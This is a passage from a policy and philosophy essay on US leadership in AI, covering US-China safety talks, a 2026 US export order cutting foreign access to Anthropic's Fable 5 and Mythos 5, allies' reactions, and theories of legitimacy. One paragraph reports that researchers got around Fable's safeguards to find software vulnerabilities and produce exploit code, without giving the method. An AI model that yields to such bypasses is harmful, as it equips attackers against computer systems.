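Liu's argument is more interesting because it does not require Amodei to be dishonest. A chief executive can sincerely believe that AI will decide the future and still benefit when investors and officials agree, so the market may reward the most alarming forecasts whether or not they are accurate. Liu still said people should take the long-term risks seriously. He didn't mention that becoming strategic infrastructure also has a drawback, which is that governments like to control such things. Hegseth threatened to use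 the Defense Production Act against Anthropic because the Pentagon thought it needed Claude.

Beijing's argument is open to the same suspicion of self-interest. Chinese companies would gain if the United States dropped its chip controls, and a government that is behind in AI benefits from a principle of equal access. Chinese officials know that others suspect them. At a Foreign Ministry briefing on the day of the signing in Shanghai, a reporter from the state broadcaster asked about claims that China was using the conference to win over developing countries and gain dominance in AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026). Dismissing Amodei's case for an American lead because of his commercial interest would mean also dismissing China's case for equal rights because of its interest in catching up. It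 is better to judge both cases on their merits.

### Inconsistency

Xiang's complaint that Amodei wants China's help while holding it back is the strongest of the four as a criticism of Amodei's plan. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American organisation, described the same problem. She told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask: if Washington wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

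The two aims are logically compatible. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms control with it. The more important question is why China would agree.

Suppose a joint slowdown would give China added safety worth *s* but make it give up progress worth *c*, and that the chip controls do it harm worth *k*. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, refusing leaves it with −*k* and agreeing leaves it with *s* − *c* − *k*, so China should agree only if *s* is greater than *c*, just as it would if there were no controls. If the United States would lift the controls in return for agreement, China should agree as long as *s* + *k* is greater than *c*. The controls therefore give the United States something to bargain with only if it is willing to lift them, and Amodei wants to keep them throughout.

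His defenders can reply that the controls work indirectly, by changing *c*. A country that cannot win a race loses little by leaving it, so a large American lead should reduce what China gives up by accepting a deal. Anthropic's claim that engagement works best from a position of strength depends on something like this. But a large lead could also increase *c*, because slowing down when it is far behind might make China's inferiority permanent, and a government that fears this would go to great lengths to avoid it. Amodei could offer reassurance, for example by naming a date or a condition for ending the controls.

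Xiang's objection does not rule out an agreement limited to safety. If both governments are frightened enough of losing control of AI, *s* may be larger than *c* for each of them, and they could make such an agreement while competing over everything else.

### Lack of authority

The last objection is that nobody gave the United States, let alone Anthropic, the right to decide how far other countries may go in AI. Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, made the general point in June, saying AI is "not the exclusive domain of major countries" (Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026)).

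Refusing to sell to a buyer is different from ruling over them, as Judge Lin's distinction between choosing a vendor and punishing one suggests. An American law that kept American chips in America would need no authority over anyone in China. But the controls also bind foreign companies that use American technology, including chipmakers in Taiwan, and Amodei's coalition would press countries outside it to join. The US government is then making decisions for people who cannot vote in American elections, and the fact that it is better than China's government does not explain why they should accept those decisions.

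So the objection defeats the claim that the United States has a right to lead, but not the weaker claim that it has good reason to try. It also gives China no authority. China's government cannot speak for the roughly 160 UN members that did not sign its agreement, and its own citizens have never chosen it in a free election. Mao told reporters in September that China was building ladders for developing countries, not pulling them up (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026)). If that is true, those countries have a reason to be grateful to China, but not to obey it.

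### The summit and the incident channel

The two governments were negotiating while the newspapers argued. At a summit in Beijing in May, they had agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), which also reports that former American officials expected the talks to give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. The Chinese commerce ministry confirmed in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) that the first conversation took place during trade negotiations in the United States in September. It was the first under the trade mechanism, though American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024.

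Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They issued separate texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House text refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and puts the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text refers to AI and puts the exchange "in November 2026".

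Neither text explained how the channel would work. In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what the November talks might settle. The two sides would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what should happen if a side failed to report. The post also called for more countries to have a voice. Its author had spoken to people close to the Chinese negotiators, so it is a reasonable, though unofficial, guide to what Beijing wanted.

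Those details were still missing in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without a threshold, each government would decide for itself when to report incidents that might embarrass its own companies. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about any of the American break-ins that summer.

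Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had predicted that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's state news agency reported that Xi called for coordination against security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but its account, reprinted as *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention an agreement about military decisions.

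Whether the November dialogue took place depends on whether the leaders' own conversation in Shenzhen counts. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the session as set for November. The leaders' conversation may have been enough for the White House, which had promised only an "exchange" in its text, but it would not have settled the technical questions on Yuyuan Tantian's list. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

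### Does cooperation need a large lead?

Anthropic expects China to cooperate on safety when the American lead is large, but the autumn agreements came when the lead in models was small. They also stayed in place when the US tightened its chip controls. On 12 November, China Daily, a state newspaper, complained that Washington was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports (China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026)). Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the US Commerce Department took steps on 16 November to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

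China will therefore talk even when it is not far behind and while export controls remain in place. But neither government has yet accepted a limit on what its developers may build, and Anthropic could argue that Beijing was responding to a large American lead after all, the one in compute.

Anthropic's theory assumes that a country with a large lead will want to use it to get a safety agreement. The events raise a difficulty for this assumption, because the United States, the leader, was more reluctant than China, at least for now. In September Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

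Xi's enthusiasm for limits on AI does not prove good faith. A country that is behind often has more to gain from limits than the country ahead. In 1946 the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed an immediate ban on atomic weapons, which his government did not yet have. Beijing could give stronger evidence of good faith by agreeing to report its own companies' failures in a way that the United States could verify.

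The Cold War also offers a rough test of Anthropic's claim. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when their forces were much closer to equal. Other things had changed by then, including each side's ability to count the other's missiles by satellite. But a large American lead did not produce the limits, and Soviet leaders spent much of the time between the two agreements building more missiles to eliminate that lead.

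## Responses from India, Europe and other countries outside the two powers

When a Chinese official objects to American leadership in AI, a defender can point to Xinjiang. That reply does not work against a Canadian or Brazilian critic, who votes in free elections. Such a critic can agree that American control of AI would be better than Chinese control and still ask why other countries should depend on the United States.

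In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026), a computing researcher at Cornell University, argues that the billions of people who live outside both powers have little say in how developers build and test AI or how governments regulate it, though their schools, hospitals and government offices are adopting it. According to his figures, summarised in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), the United States received about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10 per cent, and all other countries together 18 per cent. He also cites a Carnegie Endowment study of over 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that three-quarters of them worked for American or Chinese employers.

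Countries can have a say over a technology even when its production is concentrated elsewhere. Most countries build no airliners, but they help write international aviation rules, and their regulators can ground an unsafe plane. They can also regulate AI within their borders, as the European Union does, and keep a foreign model out. But they cannot force a foreign developer to keep supplying its model, and in June 2026 several American allies learned how much that mattered.

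### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted organisations that used it to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models running.

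The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

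Anthropic thought this was an overreaction. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight of the other models the company tested, including Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model, could produce the same attack code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if those tests are right, the controls denied British and Canadian users a capability they could have got from a Chinese model.

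| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public in many countries | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The public again | American organisations, while Anthropic discussed foreign partners with the government |

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised American officials early access to future models, quick warnings about misuse, and staff to work on the government's research priorities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government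 standoff*).

### What the allies could do about it

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told a newspaper that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Union was offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation but lost the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to check their systems, including providers of health care, power and water, Rose, Rinke and Payne report in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

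The practical damage was probably modest. Fable had been public for only three days, so few hospitals or banks can have come to rely on it. Americans also lost access, at least at first. A defender of American leadership could add that the government held back a model that might be dangerous, as safety advocates often ask, and that it changed course within three weeks, after loud public criticism. More than 170 technology executives had signed an open letter against the controls. The Chinese government would be unlikely to tolerate such a campaign against one of its own security decisions.

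The allies had no part in deciding when the controls would end or on what terms. Anthropic and the US government negotiated those, and the first organisations to get Mythos back were all American. An American company that disliked the order could have sued or gone to Congress, while Britain could only ask. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks* (Gillies, 2026) reports Carney's view that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be doing wrong if they didn't learn the lesson and diversify. Even without bad faith, a country that depends on a friendly AI leader can lose access to something it needs because the leader has made a reasonable or mistaken decision about its own security.

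In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the cutoff with Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Under pressure, his administration published more about its intelligence gathering and in 2014 added safeguards for foreigners. So allies can win concessions from a leading power, but slowly, and that power decides how much to concede. Kerry thinks the 2026 cutoff "brands allies as adversaries, moving them to do the same".

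This is awkward for Amodei's coalition, which depends on democracies sharing AI with one another. Britain and Canada would be obvious founding members, but the United States treated their citizens the same way as everyone else's. At the G7 summit in France that week, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

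Companies can also limit access without a government order. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reported that the British government's testers had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release. The EU's cybersecurity agency had just begun testing the older Mythos 5, after months of talks.

### India: access for democracies

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, set out his principles for AI at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He called them MANAV, the Hindi word for "human", with the letters standing for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate systems. Under sovereignty he included people's rights over their own data, and he wanted AI to multiply opportunities instead of creating a monopoly. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios,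 who directs the White House's science and technology office, offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy", the freedom to make their own choices, but the Commerce Department cut off their access to Fable four months later.

At the G7, Modi responded by asking for access to frontier models. He argued that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all are, and that "democratic nations should have access" to these models so that they can protect their infrastructure. His office's website, PMINDIA, published his remarks in full. They extend the lesser-evil argument to imply that if democracies should lead in AI because they can be trusted with it, the United States should let India, as a democracy, use the best models too.

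A weakness of the claim is that someone has to decide which countries count as democracies. V-Dem, the research institute that moved the United States down a category in 2026, reclassified India as an electoral autocracy in 2021. Indian voters still ended the parliamentary majority of Modi's party in 2024, which is hard to imagine in China. But if Washington applied V-Dem's categories strictly, India would have no claim to access, and if it applied its own categories, it could grant or withdraw access as it liked. Modi also asked for the benefits of AI to reach every country in the Global South, many of which are not democracies.

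*The true meaning of sovereign AI power* (2026), an opinion article in India's Hindustan Times, describes AI governance as a contest over access and predicts that it will develop through repeated bargaining. India has more bargaining power than most countries because American companies badly want access to its market of 1.4 billion people. Kenya or Bolivia would have much less to offer.

### Europe: a supplier nobody can switch off

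Many European politicians wanted independence as well as access. French President Emmanuel Macron warned American companies that Europeans would not buy their models if somebody could "flip the switch" overnight. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technological sovereignty at the European Commission, called the cutoff another wake-up call. Demands for independence came from opposing parties. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, lists the centrist Gabriel Attal alongside the far-right politicians Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders.

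Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate for the French presidency, said Europe should treat AI as it had treated nuclear power, according to the Grenada Chronicle. For a French politician, the comparison recalls the nuclear deterrent that Charles de Gaulle built. De Gaulle much preferred Washington to Moscow, but he wanted a French bomb because he doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris.

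The EU had launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative shortly before the cutoff. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that it aims to dramatically expand data centres and chip production. The German economist Clemens Fuest puts Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the United States. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI was seeking in a single funding round that autumn.

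Hindustan Times' *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* (2026) concludes that state-backed attempts to catch up with frontier models are doomed. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026), a study of India and the UAE, Joshi agrees that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, but does not think this leaves them with only the United States or China to depend on. For example, a government can ensure that essential services can run on more than one company's models, without building a frontier model itself. On the day of his warning, Macron was also exploring how Europeans could get American models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

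A Chinese model may be the least expensive protection against an American cutoff. Once a hospital in Lyon downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, neither government can switch it off, though the hospital may not get the next version and may dislike the censorship in the current one. Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer China's open-source systems. In the bad scenario of its May 2026 paper, Anthropic warned that cheap Chinese models might spread around the world, an outcome that every sudden American restriction makes more likely.

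### Carney's coalition of middle powers

Carney wanted countries such as Canada, Britain and South Korea to join European ones in a coalition, according to European Business Magazine's *‘The AI War Has Already Begun’*. He ran the Bank of Canada during the 2008 financial crisis, and compared relying on one AI provider to the risks banks took then by all trusting the same models.

The figures Vashistha cites make such a coalition look more feasible than talk of a two-country race suggests. Countries other than the United States and China received 18 per cent of new AI computing capacity, nearly twice China's share, yet Chinese companies are only a few months behind the frontier. But this comparison overstates the coalition's strength, because American companies own or rent many of the data centres in other countries, and the capacity outside the two powers is spread among nearly 200 governments,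 including the UAE's. Chinese developers also learned partly by distilling American models, and a coalition of American allies would find that harder to do openly.

A more modest coalition could pool money for a shared model, test frontier systems together and negotiate with American companies as a bloc. That would give its members more influence over the leading power. Countries too poor to join would gain little and would then depend on three powers instead of two.

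### Objections from Africa and Latin America

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that AI systems developed in the West are often unsuited to African problems, and that importing them holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure. On this view, the dependence is harmful even if access is guaranteed. Excellent American models could make it worse, because local companies would find it harder to compete.

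A defender can reply that African countries gained enormously from mobile phones they didn't invent or manufacture, and that a patient in Lagos should not have to wait for a Nigerian model if an American one can find a cure. Whether this reply holds may depend on the product. A country that uses a malaria drug designed by a foreign model depends little on that model, since the drug will still work if the model disappears, but it would depend heavily on a foreign model that ran its tax system.

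President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil objected more to how few people control AI. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was becoming concentrated among a few people and companies in an even smaller number of countries, and he wanted AI that also reflected the Global South. Brazil had announced a plan that summer to invest 23 billion reais, about $4 billion, in AI over four years. Lula's complaint applies to China as much as to the United States, but he has been more willing than Macron to work with China, which belongs with Brazil to the BRICS group of large emerging economies.

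### Governments that prefer American leadership

The case for American leadership in AI looks different in Taiwan. China claims the island as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter an attack. Authoritarian control of powerful AI is much less speculative for Taiwanese people than for Brazilians, because the Chinese military, which might use such AI against them, already practises blockading the island.

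Taiwan's government has acted on that fear without waiting for American instructions. In early 2025 it banned government agencies from using DeepSeek. In February President Lai Ching-te proposed that democracies form a partnership to supply one another with chips, and in June Taiwan put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its own export-control list. The lesser-evil argument often lacks evidence that people outside the United States want to be on the American side, and these decisions by an elected government provide it.

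Taiwan also has leverage that most allies lack. Its factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so American AI companies depend on Taiwan about as much as Taiwan depends on Washington. Its government is also taking a risk if Bauschard is right that a very large American lead could provoke a Chinese attack on the island.

Support for American leadership goes beyond Taiwan. Kerry notes that 24 governments had joined Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on cooperating to secure AI supply chains. They have good practical reasons for joining, including access to chips and protection from Chinese economic pressure. But each country can accept or refuse American leadership only for itself. Taiwan's fear of invasion doesn't give the United States authority over Brazil, which wants to remain independent.

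### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how much they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports the results as medians across countries.

| Regulator | Median share who trust it at least somewhat |
|---|---|
| European Union | 53% |
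| United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

More people in the survey trusted the United States than China, which gives some support to the comparative part of the lesser-evil argument. But a ten-point advantage is small for a country whose claim to lead depends on being much better than the alternative. In the typical country, most people did not say they trusted either. The figures also predate the cutoff, which may have lowered trust in the United States.

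Nine of the 25 countries surveyed belong to the EU, which probably helped the EU's score. All 25 hold competitive elections of some kind, so the survey doesn't measure opinion in countries like Vietnam or Saudi Arabia. The median gives Greece the same weight as India, although India has more than a hundred times as many people.

Pew asked only about regulating AI, and a respondent could consistently want American companies to develop the best models and European officials to write the rules. The EU may have done well because it had already passed a general AI law. It has no developer comparable to Anthropic or OpenAI, and hardly anyone expects it to win the AI race.

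Trust is also different from consent. A Japanese respondent who trusts the EU to regulate AI well has not agreed to obey EU regulations, and many Canadians who distrust their government still accept its laws because they can vote it out. If a survey found 90 per cent trust in American regulation, it would show that American leadership was popular abroad, which would make that leadership easier to sustain. But this popularity would not give people abroad a way to withdraw their support if American policy changed.

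Pew did not offer an international body as an option. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that about three-quarters wanted international laws on AI. Such laws are easy to favour in principle, and respondents did not have to choose between an effective American regulator and a weak global one. Still, the finding suggests that many people would reject the choice between American and Chinese leadership if they could.

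### A UN framework and the Paris Call

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Of the main proposals, only this one would give every country a seat. China's plans for AI governance also put the UN at the centre, so Beijing could support the proposal without much embarrassment.

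But Guterres cannot make anyone agree. The General Assembly's resolutions do not bind its members, and the United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, the same problem that Baruch tried to solve in 1946. Trump had opposed global rules on AI only days earlier, and Chatham House considers a minimum level of global governance a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies. A year is also very little time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate after the United States and the Soviet Union began drafting, and it covered a technology that was changing far more slowly.

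Earlier, on 9 November, a smaller group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

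The Paris Call commits two of the leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, without waiting for the American government, which is an advantage over a treaty. If they keep their promise about alerts, Canada may learn of a dangerous incident sooner than it would through Washington. But the companies decide when testing is appropriate, and no one can penalise a signer that stays silent.

Neither proposal directly addresses the allies' complaint in June. Guterres asked for a framework to manage risks and the Paris Call covers testing and incidents, but Modi and Macron wanted an assurance that American models would stay available. Anthropic could not give that assurance because it would have to obey an American export order.

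## Whether being better than the alternative gives a right to decide for others

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government decided who in allied countries could use Anthropic's best models. Most people in those countries would presumably still rather have Washington make such decisions than Beijing. Philosophers disagree about whether such a preference, even a well-founded one, gives Washington a right to decide.

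### Good institutions and the right to rule

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) argues that showing an institution to be good is different from showing that it has authority over anyone in particular. In his terms, justifying a kind of institution means answering objections to it by showing that it is morally acceptable and better than the feasible alternatives. Showing that an institution is legitimate means showing that it has a special right to impose duties on particular people, to expect them to comply, and to use force if they refuse. Simmons defends John Locke's view that this right comes from actual dealings between the institution and each person, above all from free and informed consent.

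He compares states with businesses. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and impeccable in how it treats its customers, but it can't bill someone who never bought a policy. Similarly, a coalition of democracies might offer safe, cheap AI and protect its members from hackers. Its members would owe it whatever they had promised, but a country that declined to join, such as Indonesia, would owe it nothing.

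Simmons also sets a higher standard for justification than many versions of the lesser-evil argument meet. He writes that nobody can justify an institution merely by showing it to be preferable "to the worst of the other imaginable possibilities". So a defender who compares American leadership only with Chinese leadership has not yet justified American leadership, let alone shown it to be legitimate.

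Simmons thinks people still have moral reasons not to undermine a justified state, and usually some reason to support it. But these reasons apply to every justified state, so they give a Brazilian no special duty to the United States. Building a rival AI system or buying Chinese chips is also not an attack on anyone. Even if a coalition could not survive unless everyone took part, Simmons thinks it would have no right to force the unwilling to keep it going.

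One objection is that hardly anyone has consented to the state they live in. By Simmons's standard, the American government lacks authority over most Americans, so its lack of authority over Brazilians is no special criticism. Simmons accepts that existing states fail his test. People who think ordinary democracies do have authority over their citizens need a different theory, which might also cover foreigners.

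Immanuel Kant had a different objection to requiring consent. He thought that people who live side by side without common laws threaten each other's rights just by being there, so each has a duty to join a legal order whether or not they want to. A defender of the lesser-evil argument can argue that if an AI system built in any country could escape and harm everyone, anyone who stays outside a common set of rules endangers others as well as themselves, like a driver who uses whichever side of the road they prefer. Simmons replies to Kant that an outsider who respects other people's rights is only a minor threat. That reply is weaker for AI, since even a well-meaning laboratory could lose control of its system.

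But Kant's argument gives every country, including the United States, a duty to enter a legal order that binds them all. It doesn't give other countries a duty to obey the United States, which a defender of American leadership needs to show. Stopping an imminent disaster doesn't require a right to govern either. For example, a passer-by may knock a lit match out of someone's hand at a petrol station without acquiring a right to run the station.

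### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the best case for deriving a right to rule from good results. *The Problem of Authority* (2006) revises and defends what he calls the service conception, on which authorities exist to serve the people under them. On this view, a government has authority over someone if that person would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. For example, people already have reason not to poison themselves, and most avoid it more reliably by following a drug regulator's rules than by reading clinical trials. An expert pharmacologist might do just as well by reading the trials, so the regulator could have authority over most people but not over the pharmacologist.

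Raz adds that someone can have authority over a question only if getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself. For example, even a brilliant matchmaker has no authority over whom anyone marries, because choosing one's own spouse matters more than making the best match.

This view doesn't require consent, which makes it much more promising than Simmons's for a country that wants to lead. But the relevant comparison is between following another country's rules and deciding for oneself, whereas the lesser-evil argument compares two possible leaders. Suppose Kenya's regulators would make the right decision about new AI models 70 per cent of the time on their own, 60 per cent of the time if they followed American rules and 30 per cent of the time if they followed Chinese ones. American rules are twice as reliable as Chinese ones, but Kenya has no reason to treat them as binding,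 because it does better on its own. It would have a reason if following them raised its success rate to 90 per cent.

A defender can reply that Kenya may not get the chance to decide alone, because China will dominate it if the United States does not lead. If so, Kenya has reason to follow directives that help prevent Chinese domination, such as a ban on passing restricted chips to Chinese laboratories. It would still have no reason to accept American rules on other matters.

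The leading country has its strongest claim where everyone needs a common rule. All governments have reason to want developers to report dangerous incidents quickly and in the same form. If only the country that controls the chips can get developers to comply, others may do best by accepting its rule, even if they would have written it slightly differently. But Raz also requires authorities to base their directives on the reasons of the people who must follow them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the government's aim in June as making Fable serve American interests. A rule made for that purpose might benefit Canadians, but it would not be based on their interests.

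Two critics think Raz's theory leaves out what is distinctive about democracy. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's test does not capture when a democratic government has authority. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz cannot explain why democratic decisions should be sounder than others, and so cannot give people a reason to comply with them beyond their usefulness.

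This criticism is awkward for anyone who uses Raz to support democratic leadership. If only results count, a Chinese safety agency with a better record than its American counterpart could have authority over Americans. Raz could answer that self-government is one of the matters people should decide for themselves, but then Brazilians are entitled to self-government too.

### A standard for global institutions

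Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, consider when bodies such as the World Trade Organization deserve support from people who disagree about justice. They use "legitimacy" in a weaker sense than Simmons does. In their sense, an institution is legitimate if its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if other people have reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. For example, members of a club have such a reason once they have agreed to its rules.

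Buchanan and Keohane propose three criteria for existing international bodies, but a coalition like the one Amodei proposes would also make rules across borders.

| Criterion | What it requires | How an American-led AI coalition might do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | No persistent violation of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security | Probably well, if its members did not use AI for persecution |
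| Comparative benefit | Benefits that people could not otherwise get, with no much better institution within reach | Well against Chinese domination, less clearly against a broader agreement |
| Institutional integrity | Conduct that broadly matches the institution's own procedures and goals | Badly, if members kept losing access without warning as they did in June |

The United Nations showed a lack of integrity in running its Oil-for-Food programme in the 1990s. The programme was supposed to let Iraq sell oil to pay for food without easing the pressure on Saddam Hussein, but more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to him and his associates.

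An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. The lesser-evil argument addresses only one criterion, comparative benefit, and only part of it. Buchanan and Keohane say that an institution could not make up for human rights abuses by gradually making trade freer. They would presumably say the same of a coalition that kept China behind in AI but helped its members spy on dissidents.

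An institution's claim to legitimacy also weakens if a significantly better one is feasible, provided that the better one respects basic rights and would not be too burdensome to set up. An American-led coalition could therefore lose legitimacy without behaving any worse, because the United States and China had worked out how to inspect each other's data centres. But a leading country can often stop the better institution from becoming feasible. Buchanan and Keohane partly anticipate this problem. If an institution could do much more good but steadfastly refuses to change, they take the refusal as a sign that the people in charge are incompetent or not serious about the benefits they promised. By the same reasoning, a government that blocked every plan for international inspection could not fairly cite the lack of inspection as grounds for its lead.

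They make one exception that is close to the lesser-evil argument. An institution that fails one or two of the criteria may still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, if having no institution would be grim enough, and if it has the resources and the will to correct its failings. Defenders of a democratic lead usually argue for the first two conditions. They also need to show that the coalition would reform itself even without a rival strong enough to force it to.

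Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. The consent of dictatorships adds nothing, because an illegitimate government cannot confer legitimacy. India's agreement to join Amodei's coalition would therefore count for more than the UAE's. But even democratic consent is not enough if weak countries have no realistic way to refuse. Poor democracies can hardly stay out of the World Trade Organization, and Amodei wants to make staying out of his coalition steadily less attractive.

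The main weakness of this standard is that it depends so much on judgement. A leading country could always decide that the alternatives were not feasible and its own failings not serious. Buchanan and Keohane respond by presuming that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to assess it. A secret national project to build superintelligence would have trouble avoiding that presumption.

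### A say for everyone affected, or everyone coerced

Other theorists think people are entitled to a part in decisions about their own lives, so good results alone can never give someone the right to decide for them. Fung and Gray, who edited a 2024 book on the all-affected principle, define it as the view that anyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that applying this principle strictly would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly every decision.

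Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), explains why it once made sense to let only a country's own people vote. Neighbours dealt with each other often, on many subjects and in ways that mattered greatly, so where people lived was a good guide to who had a stake. His example is Japan just before Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in 1853. If nothing Japan did affected foreigners, there was no case for consulting them. Governments now affect distant people all the time. Goodin would therefore add a tier of government above the state, with one vote for each person and power only over matters that cross borders.

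A decision to train an AI system that might escape human control could affect everyone alive, so few decisions belong more clearly in such a body, where Americans would have about 4 per cent of the votes.

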